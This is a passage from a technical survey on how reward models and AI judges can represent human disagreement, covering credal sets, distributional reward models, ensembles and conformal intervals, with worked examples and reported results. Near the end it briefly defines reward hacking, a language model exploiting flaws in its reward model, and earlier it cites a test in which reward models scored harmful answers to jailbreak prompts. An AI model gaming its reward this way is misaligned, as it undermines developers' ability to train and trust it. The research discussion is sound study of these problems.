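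Their solution is to respect unanimity only when people value the possible outcomes the same way. The duel does not qualify, because each man's best outcome is the other's worst. Under this weaker principle, the Commission may use any weighted average of the probabilities that at least one government finds plausible, so its range can extend from 10% to 60%. The principle still gives guidance when the governments' ranges don't overlap. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the Commission's range could still extend from 10% to 60%.

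Either way, the group has one weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights, so this approach represents uncertainty about facts more fully than uncertainty about values. *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* extends utilitarian aggregation to people who each have several possible utility functions, perhaps because they are unsure of their tastes or because the planner can't fully observe those tastes.

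A group also needs a policy for members who have no ranking. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study a principle that respects unanimity even among people with unexpressed opinions. They prove that this principle usually lets one person's tastes decide for the whole group. They attribute this to spurious unanimity, which can occur even when everyone has the same set of probabilities. An annotator's failure to rank two answers is worth recording, but a system shouldn't treat it as agreement.

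### If the group has to act anyway

A chatbot has to give some answer, so critics can fairly object that keeping a set of weights only postpones the choice between them. No choice is needed when all the permitted weights lead to the same option, as they do in the Pell Grant example when w is between 1/2 and 2, but one is still needed when they lead to different options.

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, argues that people can decide without resolving the conflict behind the decision. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. The man can join without believing that joining is best, all things considered. Levi thinks groups can do the same, and that Arrow's contradiction arises because Arrow insists that society settle every conflict before it chooses. In his view, the need to decide does not "mandate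 or even excuse unjustified resolution of conflict". Levi objects to comparisons between people only when they are made without a reason.

If a system that makes many decisions treats one forced choice as proof that the group's weights are 60 to 40, it will apply those weights to later cases that nobody had in mind. It can keep the weights open by recording that it acted without settling the conflict.

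Leaving the weights open can make every group worse off over a series of decisions. Suppose one programme takes three points from group 1 and gives one to group 2, and a later programme takes three points from group 2 and gives one to group 1. Each programme is better than doing nothing under some weights, so a system that used different weights each time could accept both, leaving each group two points worse off. Fixed weights would prevent this, because the two programmes together are worth −2 times the sum of the weights, so at least one of them must score worse than doing nothing.

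A system that evaluated both programmes together would also avoid the mistake, since both groups prefer doing nothing to having both. But it can't always predict the second decision when it makes the first, so the critics are partly right. Over a long series of connected decisions, a system needs either consistent weights or a record of how much its earlier choices harmed each group.

The system can also derive a complete ranking from the set when it needs one. Danan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any consistent way of completing a group's ranking amounts to choosing how cautious to be about each option. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, look for the complete ranking that changes the group's choices least. For every menu of options, they count the differences between the options that nothing on the menu beats under the original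 ranking and those that nothing beats under the complete one. They prove that the closest complete ranking keeps every preference in the original, so it never reverses a unanimous one. For options on a grid, where one beats another only by doing at least as well on both criteria and better on one, the closest ranking ranks them by the sum of their two coordinates. Averaging with equal weights can therefore be a reasonable last step even for someone who keeps the set.

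That last step still loses information. Suppose the two utility functions in the career example belong to two people choosing a career for their niece. Both rank better-paid law above ordinary law, but they disagree about how either compares with music. By Nishimura and Ok's measure, the closest complete ranking ties music with better-paid law and puts both above ordinary law. It differs from the original on only one menu, the choice between music and ordinary law, where it picks music although one of them prefers law. Although this ranking can be worked out from the two functions, it doesn't contain enough information to recover them.

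## Is a single probability distribution over scores enough?

A distributional reward model is simpler than a set of score functions. It gives each answer one distribution over scores. That distribution can show that people disagree, and anyone who needs a single number can calculate one from it. If that is enough, developers don't need credal sets.

### The case for stopping at one distribution

Developers already have several rules for using scores they don't fully trust. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of deserving a score of 3 and a 20% chance of deserving −1. One rule uses the average, 2.2. Another uses the worst case, −1. A third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

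cautious score = −k × log(average of e^(−r/k))

Here r runs over the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and a smaller k means more caution. In the example, the result is 2.06 when k is 10, 0.54 when k is 1 and −0.84 when k is 0.1. It approaches the average as k grows and the worst case as k shrinks. Subtracting the variance divided by 2k from the average gives the same result if the distribution is normal (bell-shaped), but in this example it would give −10.6 when k is 0.1, far below the lowest score the answer could deserve. A developer who has the whole distribution can therefore be as cautious as they like without using a set, if the probabilities are accurate.

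Researchers can also check a distribution against people's ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* does this with the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. Turning the model's distribution for an answer into the annotators' distribution would require moving the probability by an average of 0.80 rating points, compared with 1.03 if the same overall distribution of ratings were used for every answer. The model's distribution had several separate peaks for 63% of the answers that received both low and high ratings. It also had several peaks for 38% of the answers whose ratings were within one point of each other, so several peaks are only a rough sign of disagreement.

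The spread was most useful for identifying which decisions to set aside. When the researchers excluded the 30% of decisions on which the model was least certain, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark. When the model had to choose an answer every time, penalising spread helped by less than 0.4 points.

Surveys give similar support. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small language model on survey questions about politics, religion and culture. On questions not used in training, the model's distribution of answers averaged a distance of 0.13 from the public's. The original model averaged 0.22, measured across the whole dataset.

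In both studies, people had rated each answer or answered each question directly, so the training data contained information about the distribution. Most preference data consists of comparisons, which don't include scores. For the version of the diffusion model that learned only from comparisons, the developers had to make up target scores, so they centred each pair on zero and put the preferred answer one point above the rejected one.

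### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two models in 2023 that learn distributions from comparisons alone. The mean-and-variance model gives each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To predict a comparison, it draws one score for each answer and calculates the chance that A's is higher. If an annotator picks A, the loss is

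−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose A's mean is one point above B's. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76% of people will pick A, and the loss is 0.27 for a vote for A and 1.43 for a vote for B. If both are 3, the prediction falls to 59% and the losses are 0.52 and 0.90. Wide distributions therefore fit better when annotators often disagree with the ranking of the means.

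The categorical model assigns a probability to each score in an evenly spaced list. To find the chance that A beats B, it adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which A's score is higher, counting ties as half. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. If A is equally likely to score 1 or 5 and B always scores 3, the model predicts a 50% chance that A wins, and the loss is 0.69 whichever one the annotator chooses.

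Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread to represent hidden context, such as differences between annotators, rather than doubt caused by limited data. Hahami and colleagues want it to represent the reward model's own uncertainty. Someone who sees only a wide distribution can't tell which of these it represents, so they can't tell whether more judgements would narrow it.

### Helpful answers that do harm

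The main test of the 2023 models used HH, Anthropic's dataset. Annotators had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models' input did not include which criterion the annotators had used, so the two criteria had the same effect as two groups of people with different values.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer, and they counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' choices of the more helpful answer to harmless prompts.

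| Reward model | Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the 0.01 quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
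| Categorical, using the 0.01 quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard model when the researchers ranked answers by mean score. They did better only when the ranking used the 0.01 quantile, the score that an answer has a 1% chance of falling below. A harmful but helpful answer scores well on one criterion and badly on the other, so ranking by the bottom of the distribution penalises it. Learning a distribution made this ranking possible, since a single score has no lower quantile, but did not reduce the errors by itself.

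Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the models to detect that the combined data mixed two criteria. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 with the helpfulness data, 0.77 with the harmlessness data and only 0.53 with both. A low share is a useful warning about a dataset, but it doesn't identify the two criteria.

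### Detecting contested answers

Finding the individual pairs that divide people is harder. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, tested whether reward models could pick out contested pairs, meaning those with significant preferences in both directions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair from the rest. Guessing scores 0.5.

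| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with a single score | 0.494 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, new training | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Categorical, trained on 1-to-5 ratings | not tested | 0.648 |

For models that give a single score, the researchers treated a small difference between two scores as a sign of disagreement, and this worked no better than guessing. The distributional models did better, but even the best one would rank the wrong pair as more contested about 35 times in 100.

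The new training used information that the 2023 loss doesn't use. It treated a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The model learned to predict how often annotators chose each category. This model also predicted the preferred answer much more often than the model with the 2023 loss (66% against 53% on MultiPref). The best detector used even more information, learning from annotators' ratings of each answer. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from richer data and not from outputting a distribution.

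Even a weak detector can help find the worst cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some answers complied and others refused. Another 8 were ambiguous requests.

### Losing track of who holds which view

Both of the 2023 models draw the scores of A and B independently, as if different people had judged them. In the earlier example of overlapping intervals, half the people score A at 2 and half at 8, while half score B at 1 and half at 7. A scores higher in three of the four combinations, so independent draws predict that 75% of people prefer A. But everyone prefers A in population 1, where the same group gives both low scores, and only half do in population 2. To fit the votes in either population, the models would have to learn distributions that don't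 match the scores people give. The new training in *Diverging Preferences* partly allows for this by assuming that scores are more strongly correlated when more annotators call a tie.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that using a separate distribution for each option also hides unfairness that builds up over a series of decisions. Suppose group 1 values A and B at 8 and C at 2, while group 2 values A and B at 2 and C at 8. All three options have the same distribution, half at 2 and half at 8. But choosing A and then B gives group 1 a total of 16 and group 2 a total of 4, while choosing A and then C gives each group 10.

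Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this is not a problem when a language model learns from single replies, because the risk of a reply depends only on its own distribution. That seems right for a rule applied to each reply separately, such as the 0.01 quantile. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether everybody prefers A to B.

Their own method learns a set of complete reward functions. It starts with a pool of random candidates and goes through the recorded comparisons in random order, keeping only the candidates that rank each pair as the annotator did and skipping any comparison that would eliminate them all. Repeating this with different orders selects functions that satisfy different annotators. The method then makes small random changes to the selected functions to produce the next pool.

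On the same jailbreak test, the average of these functions scored the harmful answer higher in 17.6% of cases, and their 10th percentile did so in 15.0%. The categorical model did slightly better, at 13.4%, but it used a more extreme quantile. Keeping whole functions therefore made the average much safer in this test, but the results don't show that a set of functions beats a single distribution when both use a cautious rule.

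### How many reward functions are enough?

Halpern and colleagues propose weighted collections of reward functions, which also preserve complete points of view. They require the average squared gap between the collection's vote shares and the annotators' to be at most ε, a looser condition than perfect pairwise calibration. If ε is 0.01, the gap is typically about ten percentage points.

The number of functions needed doesn't depend on how many people there are. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and give each one's reward function equal weight. For a pair on which a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared gap is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the expected average squared gap across pairs is at most 0.01, so at least one collection of 25 must be that accurate. Halpern and colleagues use a sampling argument to prove that on the order of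 1/ε functions are always enough. But they prove that finding a perfectly calibrated collection is NP-hard even with one prompt and exact vote shares, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

Developers can't pick annotators this way, because nobody observes an annotator's full reward function. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the collection one reward model at a time. They train the first model to match the vote shares, calculate where its predictions are wrong, and train the second to correct those errors. They recalculate all the weights after adding each model.

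They trained eight models on each of four datasets. In one dataset, the votes came from AI scoring models rather than people. Two to four functions were enough to predict the vote shares on new prompts better than the best possible single function, and the gains tapered off at around six. However, the single function had to predict that everyone would pick the same answer, which gives a squared error of at least 0.16 on a pair that splits 60–40. A Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares can predict 60% with one function, so the result doesn't show that several functions predict votes better than such a model.

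A collection could also match the vote shares by including extreme functions that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but this guarantee is weak for contested data because it covers only functions that disagree with annotators more than twice as often as the best possible function does. In MultiPref, 63% of annotators on average chose the majority answer, so the best function disagrees at least 37% of the time, and an outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time. The worst possible function disagrees only 63% of the time, so no function would count as an outlier.

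### Different populations, same comparisons

The main objection to reporting one distribution is that comparisons don't determine which one is correct. Suppose annotators compare three answers in pairs, and every pair splits 50–50. At least two very different populations fit these votes:

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank | Share whose favourite is Y | Share who rank Y last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
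| Population 1 | X, Y, Z | Z, Y, X | 0% | 0% |
| Population 2 | Y, X, Z | Z, X, Y | 50% | 50% |

Y is a compromise in population 1 and divides people in population 2. Any mixture of the two populations also produces 50–50 votes, so infinitely many populations fit the data. We can infer only that Y is the favourite of between 0% and 50% of people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a related construction, in which people with definite preferences produce exactly the same comparison data as people who are indifferent.

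Forced choices can also hide people who have no ranking. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) calculate how many there could be. If 60% pick A and 40% pick B, anywhere from 0% to 80% of people could have no ranking. At the upper limit, 80% have no ranking and choose by coin toss, which gives each answer 40% of the votes, and the other 20% all prefer A.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers need both repeat questions and an option to abstain to recover what the votes leave out. Repeat questions measure lasting disagreement by the gap between rates described earlier, and the option to abstain measures how many people have no ranking. In simulations, the researchers used this information to decide whether to treat a split as noise, personalise the answers or ask people for more information. With at most 64 repeated pairs of answers and 64 votes with an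 abstain option for each question, the two additions together reliably identified the right course, while either one alone confused some cases. The simulated annotators answered independently each time, whereas real ones may remember their first answer.

Even this would not separate the two populations in the table, because everyone in both has a firm view on every pair. To tell them apart, developers must know which answers to different questions came from the same person. People who prefer X to Y also prefer Y to Z in population 1, but prefer Z to Y in population 2.

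Further assumptions can also narrow the possibilities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) assumes that preferences come from a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, and in simulations its method usually recovers the correct mixture. The method fails when there is too much noise or when many components have highly correlated scores. The second problem is serious for human values, because people who disagree about a few moral questions may agree about most others. Similarly, Flanigan and Si prove that a certain kind of pairwise comparison gives no information about how much weight a person gives to some priorities.

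### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

Another problem with the mean-and-variance model is that different scores can give the same predictions. If we double every mean and every standard deviation, the fraction in the model's loss stays the same, and so does every prediction. Adding a constant to all the means doesn't change the predictions either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, conclude that comparisons alone determine neither the level of the scores nor their scale.

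This is harmless if developers only rank answers by their means or by a quantile, because the order stays the same. It matters for rules that use the variance. Suppose answer A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while answer B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting half the variance from each mean gives 1.5 for A and about 1.4 for B. If we double all four numbers, the same rule gives 2 for A and 2.5 for B, so the order reverses even though both versions predict the same votes.

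The scale can even vary from prompt to prompt, since annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. A wider distribution for one prompt therefore does not prove that people disagree more about it. The training that used ties and strengths of preference fixes the scale with cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5, which may be one reason it detected contested pairs better than the 2023 loss did.

Fang and colleagues add two anchor labels, which record whether an answer passes a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 2. Two thresholds therefore determine the mean and standard deviation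 if the distribution is normal.

In the experiments on preference data, however, other AI models scored each answer, and Fang and colleagues set the thresholds for the anchor labels at fixed quantiles of those scores. One outside score per answer doesn't indicate whether people disagreed about it, so these labels can't show that the learned spread measures human disagreement.

For a small language model trained on MultiPref, adding anchors raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73% to between 78% and 82%. Some of this gain may have come from the outside models' knowledge, which the competing methods did not receive. Asking annotators to apply the two thresholds themselves would be a better test.

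### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept all of this and still report one distribution. When we don't know how often a coin lands heads, we can assign probabilities to its possible biases and average over them. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know which population produced the votes can assign prior probabilities to the possible populations. Averaging over them gives one distribution, which is all a system needs to maximise expected value. If the developer considers all mixtures of populations 1 and 2 equally likely, the expected share of people whose favourite is Y is 25%.

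Each coin toss gives information about the coin's bias, so two people who start with different priors will usually come to agree. But separate, anonymous comparisons of X, Y and Z give no information about the mixture, because every mixture predicts the same votes. If a second developer thinks that population 1 is more likely and starts with an expected share of 10%, the two developers will still report 25% and 10% after a billion comparisons.

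Someone who reads "25%" can't tell where the figure came from. It could mean that a quarter of the people in a large survey named Y as their favourite, or it could come entirely from the developer's prior. The reader can rely on it in the first case, but in the second they should ask for different data before making a decision that depends on it.

The developer could instead report the full second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible populations without averaging over them. The reader would then learn that the share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. This is much better than a single figure, but the distribution also treats every value in that range as equally likely, and that assumption still comes from the prior. A set gives the same range without the assumption.

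Bayesians object that a set can throw away useful knowledge. If earlier surveys suggest that answers like Y are rarely anyone's favourite, a prior can assign more probability to low shares, whereas the range treats 0% and 50% alike. A supporter of sets could exclude the least plausible populations, but would then have to justify the cutoff. The range from 0% to 50% also depends on assumptions, such as that the 50–50 votes are exact.

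People also disagree about what a prior is for. Many Bayesians hold that probabilities describe a person's uncertainty, so a person may use them even with little evidence. Supporters of sets of priors reply that someone may have no reason to prefer one prior to another, and that choosing one would then misrepresent what they know. Even a person who has an exact prior may be able to write down only an approximation, and would then need to check whether similar priors give different results.

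Readers of the report most need to know which figures the data support and which depend on the prior. The developer could report that half of annotators prefer X to Y, with an ordinary error bar. For the share whose favourite is Y, they could give their estimate of 25% and add that any figure from 0% to 50% would fit the votes equally well.

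## How can a reward model produce an interval, and what does the interval cover?

A developer can work out a range such as 0% to 50% by hand for three answers, but a reward model that scores millions of answers needs an automatic method. Researchers have several, and they produce intervals that look alike but mean different things. Some intervals show how far a score might move with more training data, while others predict the range in which an answer's rating will fall.

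### Ensembles and other error bars

The simplest method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see how far apart their scores are. The members of an ensemble usually differ only in their random starting values, whereas Halpern and colleagues train the members of their weighted collections to match annotators' vote shares.

*RewardUQ* compares four common methods. The first trains 20 small scoring networks on top of one fixed language model. The second trains eight sets of extra weights throughout the language model, known as LoRA adapters. The third uses one model and scores each answer 20 times, switching off a random part of a late layer each time. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, fits a single layer of weights and calculates from a formula how uncertain those weights are. In each case, the interval is

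average score ± β × spread

where the spread is a standard deviation and the developer chooses β. *RewardUQ* sets it to 2 for two of the methods and 0.5 for the Bayesian one. No theorem says how often such an interval will contain the correct score.

Here is an invented ensemble of five models, with β = 2:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
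| Answer A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.57 to 1.83 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.27 to 1.53 |

*RewardUQ* bounds the chance that someone prefers A by combining the top of A's interval with the bottom of B's, and then the reverse, which gives a range of 28% to 83%. But every model scores A exactly 0.3 above B and so predicts 57%. The models differ only in the general level of their scores, which comparisons cannot determine. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem by penalising ensemble members whose scores drift away from zero. Calculating the interval from the five models' score differences would remove it.

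The researchers trained the four methods on up to three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They counted a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals did not overlap, and ranked methods by how often their confident predictions were right and how rarely they were wrong. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the 20 small networks did better on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, since methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to score answers. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

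Calibration was reasonable. Predicted probabilities usually differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the frequencies usually fell outside the bounds by less than 0.04. A low second figure is easy to achieve, because a method that always reported 0% to 100% would score zero. Both figures come from grouping different pairs of answers, each with one recorded preference. If a model predicts 70% for 100 pairs and is right about 70 of them, it counts as calibrated whether people split 70–30 on every pair or all agree on each one.

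### Disagreement does not widen these intervals

*RewardUQ* assumes that each answer has one fixed score and that the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for all the randomness in people's choices. Under that assumption, limited data is the only source of uncertainty in a reward model.

The Bayesian head shows this most clearly. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the spread of a score depends on which answers were compared and how often, but not on which answer won. Suppose that answers have a single feature, with a value of 1 for A and 0 for B. Each comparison of A and B contributes the square of the difference in features, which is 1 whichever answer wins. After n comparisons, the spread of A's score is therefore about 1/√n, or 0.71 after two comparisons and 0.03 after a thousand. A thousand people who all prefer A would produce the same spread as a thousand who are evenly split or a thousand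 who can't rank the pair.

Votes can affect the width of an ensemble's interval, but with enough comparisons of the same pair, the members should all learn the same score difference, and the interval narrows around it. Members that share a language model and a dataset can also make the same mistake, and the interval will then be narrow and wrong.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction provides the guarantee that these error bars lack. It measures how wrong a model has been on examples with known answers and uses those errors to set the interval's width. Most of the work on ratings applies it to AI judges, like the ones Guerdan and colleagues tested.

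Suppose a judge rates summaries from 1 to 5, and a developer wants intervals that contain the human rating 80% of the time. The developer sets aside nine summaries that people have rated. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, then works like this:

1. Run the judge on the nine summaries and record the gap between its score and the human rating each time. In order of size, the gaps might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.7.
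2. Add one to the number of summaries, multiply by the desired coverage and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so take the eighth smallest gap, which is 1.0.
3. Add and subtract that gap from the judge's score for any new summary. A score of 3.6 gives an interval from 2.6 to 4.6.

If the new summary comes from the same source as the other nine, its gap is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the interval contains the human rating. This holds even if the judge is bad, but the intervals will be wide.

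The proof assumes that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. It also guarantees coverage only on average. If the intervals contained the rating for every uncontroversial summary and for 60% of the controversial ones, and the two kinds were equally common, coverage would still be 80%.

In this simple version, readers also learn little about an individual summary from the width. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses this version with whole-number ratings. If the chosen gap is 1, a score of 3 always gives the range 2 to 4 and a score of 5 always gives 4 to 5, however hard the text was to judge. More elaborate versions let the width vary with the example.

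### How wide are the intervals for AI judges?

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine such methods with three AI judges, aiming for 90% coverage. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The table shows their preferred method, R2CCP, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. An interval covering the whole scale would have a width of 4.

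| What the judge rated | Average width | Coverage | Coverage after adjusting the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Summaries: relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 93.4% |
| Summaries: coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| Reasoning: maths problems | 2.15 | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| Reasoning: reading comprehension | 2.96 | 85.9% | 89.5% |

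The adjustment moves each endpoint to a rating that people could give. It helps because many human ratings lay just outside the original intervals, and it hardly changes the average width. Even so, an interval for coherence rules out only about a third of the scale.

Coverage on reasoning tasks was often too low. Sheng and colleagues suggest that this is because those datasets are small, with about 200 examples each. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because the guarantee holds on average for a calibration set of any size. One method averaged only 73% coverage on reading comprehension before the adjustment, which suggests that the way the researchers ran it did not meet the theorem's conditions.

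Intervals can have high coverage and still be too wide to be useful. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tests judges that rate answers about images, some methods reported an interval of 1 to 5 for every example.

When GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of summaries, the midpoint of the interval was a better point estimate than the judge's own score, with a mean squared error of 0.44 compared with 3.91. Most of this gain came from correcting how the judge used the scale. The midpoints ranked the summaries only slightly better than an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

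*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of three judges by taking a weighted average of their endpoints and then recalibrating the result. For coherence, the combined intervals had a width of 2.44 and covered 92.9% of ratings. The judges' separate intervals had an average width of 2.45 and the same average coverage. The other results follow the same pattern, so combining the intervals brings no clear gain.

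### An interval for an average rating hides the range of views

In the summary datasets that both papers use, three people rated each summary, and the average of their ratings is treated as the correct rating. If one summary receives 3, 3 and 3 and another receives 1, 3 and 5, the correct rating for both is 3. A perfect judge could report a zero-width interval at 3 for both summaries, and it would contain the correct rating both times, even though two of the three people gave the second summary a 1 and a 5.

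Researchers can change what the interval has to cover. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) calibrates against the labels that experts would assign rather than a majority vote. If a third of people would rate a summary 1, a third 3 and a third 5, an interval that covers 90% of their ratings has to run from 1 to 5. Such an interval widens when people disagree, but it would also run from 1 to 5 if ratings were spread evenly over the scale, or if each person wavered between 1 and 5.

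*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) predicts a credal set (a set of probability distributions) that should contain the distribution of annotators' labels. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution, which is a stricter test than covering one label. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) measures coverage of the distribution and coverage of the label separately, and points out that a set can miss the true distribution and still lead to a prediction that includes the right label.

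To calibrate a credal set, developers need examples for which they know the distribution of opinion. If an example has only four votes, the recorded shares can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. With labels this rough, the guarantee in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* applies to the recorded shares. Extending it to the true shares requires an assumption about how far the recorded shares can be from them. Preference datasets with many judgements per item, such as DICES, are the most suitable.

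### Quantile intervals and their effect on training

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the reward model itself. The model outputs a series of quantiles, and the median serves as the ordinary score. Training for the 0.9 quantile, for example, penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

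Eleven quantiles from 0 to 1 have ten gaps between them, and each gap should contain 10% of the probability. For each calibration example, the method finds the smallest number of adjacent gaps for which the shortest stretch includes the recorded score. It then picks a number that is enough for 90% of the examples. If that number is nine, the interval for a new answer is the shortest stretch of nine gaps. The interval is therefore wider where the predicted scores vary more.

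Pan and colleagues prove the usual guarantee of average coverage, and also that, with enough data, coverage should be close to 90% for nearly every individual answer. The second proof assumes the distribution of scores has a single peak. An answer that half of people love and half hate would break this assumption, and a single interval would have to include middle scores that nobody gives. The datasets in the experiments have only one score per answer, so the intervals cover the next recorded score, and we can't tell from their width how much of the variation comes from people disagreeing.

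The intervals are meant to stop training from relying on scores the reward model is unsure of. In GRPO, a common training method, the language model writes several answers to a prompt. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, and the size of each adjustment depends on how many standard deviations the score is from the average. Pan and colleagues give an example with four answers. A concise, helpful one scores 8 and a wordy one full of buzzwords scores 20, which pulls the average up to 9. The helpful answer is then 0.15 standard deviations below the average, and the wordy one is 1.66 above it.

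Their remedy treats the width of an interval as noise. It first estimates a signal variance, which is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. It then divides each answer's distance from the average by the square root of the signal variance, not by the ordinary standard deviation, and multiplies the result by

signal variance / (signal variance + that answer's noise variance)

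Suppose the wordy answer's interval implies a noise variance of 100 and the other three each imply 4. The group's scores have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is 28, so the signal variance is about 16. The wordy answer's adjustment then falls from +1.66 to 11/4 × 16/116, or about +0.38, so training reinforces it less. But training still discourages the helpful answer, whose adjustment goes from −0.15 to −1/4 × 16/20, or about −0.20, because the method still compares it with the inflated average of 9 and now divides the difference by a smaller number.

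The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, which is when a language model exploits flaws in the reward model, but the experiments only test predictions on fixed datasets. When the researchers kept the half of each method's predictions that it was most certain about, their method's predictions explained 54% of the variation in helpfulness scores, compared with 53% for the best alternative and 36% for a random half. They leave the effect on training a language model to future work. The guarantee is also weakest during that training, because training changes the model's answers and makes them less like the calibration examples.

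Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with conformal weights in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*. Their sets measure how typical an answer is of the model's output, and training gives less weight to comparisons between atypical answers. Quality rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, as judged by GPT-4o. The weights describe how reliable the answers are and contain no information about what people value.

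### Learning several utility functions from one person's choices

A different line of work starts with choices in which people may keep more than one option. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, imagine a shopper who cares about both the speed and the weight of a laptop. Suppose three laptops have these values for her:

| | Speed | Lightness |
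|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| R | 0 | 1 |

She rejects Q because P beats it on both counts, and keeps P and R because neither beats the other on both. The model's only data are the laptops' features and which ones she kept. It looks for a set of utility functions such that, for each rejected laptop, some kept laptop scores higher on every function, and no kept laptop scores higher than another kept laptop on every function. It also allows for some mistakes in her choices.

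Each utility function is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar options tend to have similar values. To choose the number of functions, the researchers start with one and add more until the model stops getting better at predicting choices left out of its training data.

They tested this on five datasets of physical measurements, such as the roughness, strength and stretch of 3D-printed parts. A simulated chooser kept both options in a pair unless one was better on all three measurements. The model identified three utility functions and predicted 88% to 93% of new choices correctly. They also trained a model with one utility function, tossing a coin to pick the winner whenever the chooser had kept both options. Its accuracy was 74% to 84%. Accuracy was higher when they instead picked the option that was better on two of the three measurements, and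 on one dataset this slightly beat the model with several functions.

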